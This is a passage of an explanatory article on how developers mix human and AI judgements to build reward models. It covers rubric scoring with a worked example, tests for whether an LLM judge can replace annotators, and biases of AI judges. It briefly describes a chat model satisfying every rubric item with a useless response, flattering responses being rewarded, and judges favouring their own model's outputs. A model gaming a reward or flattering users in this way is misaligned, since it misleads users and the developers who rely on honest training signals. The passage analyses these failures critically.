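The selected mixture produced better reward models than human or AI judgements alone. The method also worked in simulations on three other datasets. Human judgements helped most with prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complicated, so it may not be best to give people only the most dangerous or difficult prompts.

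However, the division depends on the test the developer chooses. If the test contains few questions about tact or religion, sending those questions to people won't improve the score much, and the program may send them to the AI judge. Better performance than with human labels alone also doesn't mean the AI labels were more correct, since they may only have been more consistent with the test.

Skywork-Reward-V2, the small reward model mentioned earlier that beat a much larger one, divided the work differently. A few annotators judged some of the pairs, and models used those judgements as guidance to select and label the rest. This lets a few careful judgements influence millions of pairs, but it also spreads the annotators' mistakes. If they all overlook a kind of error, the models may treat it as acceptable throughout the collection.

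### Criteria from people, checks by a model

People can also decide what counts as a good response and leave the checking to a model. They write a rubric, which lists criteria and gives each one points. An AI judge then decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the program calculates a score:

score = points for the criteria met / total of all positive points

Criteria for faults have negative points, which count in the top of the fraction but not the bottom. Suppose the teacher from the earlier example asks for five ways to regain enthusiasm for their career. One response opens with flattery and gives five sensible but general ideas. The other is plain, friendly and specific, but recommends a grant that doesn't exist.

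| Criterion | Points | Flattering response | Response with the invented grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives five distinct ideas | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fits the ideas to a teacher | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Has a friendly, restrained tone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Recommends something that doesn't exist | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Score | | 5/10 = 0.5 | 4/10 = 0.4 |

The flattering response wins only because the last criterion has a weight of −6. With a weight of −4, the other response would score 0.6. That response would score a perfect 1.0 if the judge failed to detect that the grant is fictional, since a written criterion doesn't supply the information needed to apply it.

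Experts are most useful for writing criteria that an ordinary reviewer wouldn't think of, and for weighting them. A doctor might specify which symptoms require urgent care, and a lawyer might specify which deadline a tenant must know about. An AI judge can then use the same rubric to grade every response the chat model writes to a given prompt during reinforcement learning. If experts judged the responses directly, they would have to read each new one or leave the grading to a reward model. Unlike a reward model's score, a rubric score also shows which criteria a response failed.

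A rubric covers only what its writers expected to matter, so a chat model can satisfy every item with a response that nobody would find useful. For example, it might give five distinct ideas for teachers that all require quitting their jobs immediately.

Indirect evidence suggests that written criteria improve an AI judge's agreement with people more on some tasks than on others. Lee and colleagues compared a simple request to choose the better response with detailed instructions like those for human reviewers. When the judge didn't first explain its reasoning, the detailed instructions raised its agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries and from 69.4% to 70.1% on harmlessness, while agreement on helpfulness went from 67.8% to 67.6%. The evidence is indirect because these were general instructions, not a rubric for each prompt.

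Using the judge directly during reinforcement learning may help more than refining its instructions. Lee and colleagues had a small version of PaLM 2 grade each new response from 1 to 10, and used the grades as the reward instead of training a reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a chat model trained with a reward model, which had itself been trained on the same judge's comparisons. With direct grading, the judge stays the same while the chat model changes, and no second model has to be trained to imitate it. A judge that uses a rubric can have the same advantage, although checking each criterion separately takes more computing.

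Developers can also combine several AI judges, each with a different rubric, and use people's preferences to learn how much weight to give each judge. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) proposes this partly because AI judges can be unstable and sensitive to the rubric. To compare rubrics fairly with direct judgements, a company could give two groups of experts the same number of hours, with one group writing rubrics and the other comparing responses. People outside both groups would then judge the chat models trained on each group's work.

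### When may a model replace a reviewer?

Agreement of 78% doesn't by itself show whether a model is good enough, since people also disagree. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the model with individual people. Their test needs at least three people who have all judged the same 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one person aside.
2. On each item, check whether the model or that person is closer to the judgements of the remaining people. A tie counts in favour of both.
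3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model.
4. Test statistically whether the model's figure is higher than the person's figure minus a margin, ε, which allows for the lower cost of the model.
5. Repeat this for every person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that, out of 100 items, the model is closer on 25, the reviewer is closer on 20, and 55 are tied. The model does at least as well as the reviewer on 80% of the items, and the reviewer does at least as well as the model on 75%. With a margin of 10 points, the evidence has to show that the model's rate is above 65%, not 75%. One hundred items are enough for this at the usual 5% significance level, before a correction for testing several people. With the same proportions in 50 items, the result narrowly misses significance.

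Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten text and image datasets, each with 3 to 13 annotators, who ranged from crowd workers to experts. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one version of the prompt. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped, while asking for step-by-step reasoning did not bring similar gains. Lee and colleagues found nearly the reverse with PaLM 2, so developers have to test the prompt on their own task.

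The researchers tried several models and prompts on each dataset, and one success was enough for it to count towards the nine out of ten, so the result doesn't justify replacing people in general. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to the more common case where different people judge different items. Its program repeatedly draws a few human judgements of each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than an acceptable amount. About 100 items are often enough for the test. Models passed in only about half of the set-ups, depending mainly on the task.

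Both tests measure agreement with people, not correctness. If three reviewers all miss the invented grant, a judge that also misses it will score higher than one that catches it. For facts, it makes more sense to compare the judge with a specialist who has checked the answer, and Calderon and colleagues include a version of their test for a single expert. They also suggest a version that accounts for minority opinions, because a judge that always sides with the majority could otherwise pass.

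### Biases people share with AI judges, and biases AI judges add

An AI judge can agree with people because it shares their biases. Dubois and colleagues found that crowd workers and the AI reviewers simulating them both favoured longer responses and lists. Replacing people with such a judge leaves these biases in the training data. It may also make length and lists look like confirmed signs of quality, because two supposedly different sources favour them.

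AI judges also add biases. The simulated reviewers favoured the first response they saw and responses from the same model that was doing the judging. Lee and colleagues also found that the order of responses affected PaLM 2, especially its smaller versions. A company can correct for order by showing the judge each pair in both orders, but this doesn't correct a judge's preference for its own style, which is the same in either position. Using judges from several model families may help, unless they learned similar preferences from similar text.

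Consistency can make such a bias more harmful. On a measure of how much judgements varied, people scored 0.35 and the single GPT-4 prompt scored 0.1. Low variation is useful if the judge is right, but it also means that the judge repeats the same mistake on thousands of pairs, because it applies mostly the same habits each time, whereas the habits of 200 reviewers would differ somewhat.

### What companies disclose about the mix

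OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into its labelling process. The accounts of Project Lily published in 2026 don't mention a model-written critique among the contractor's steps, and they describe a ban on contractors using AI themselves. A critic supplied by OpenAI might not conflict with that ban, since OpenAI would know which comments came from a model. OpenAI's 2025 account of the sycophantic ChatGPT update lists several kinds of reward signal, but it doesn't give the weight of each or the number of underlying judgements that came from people.

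NVIDIA discloses more, including the sources of the RLHF data for Nemotron-Cascade 2. The reward model for Nemotron-Cascade 2 is a language model that learns from people's judgements and then does the grading. Even a complete count of the human labels wouldn't show how much people influence the result. A small set of human judgements can train the judge that grades everything else, and even a large set may have little effect compared with automatic rewards.
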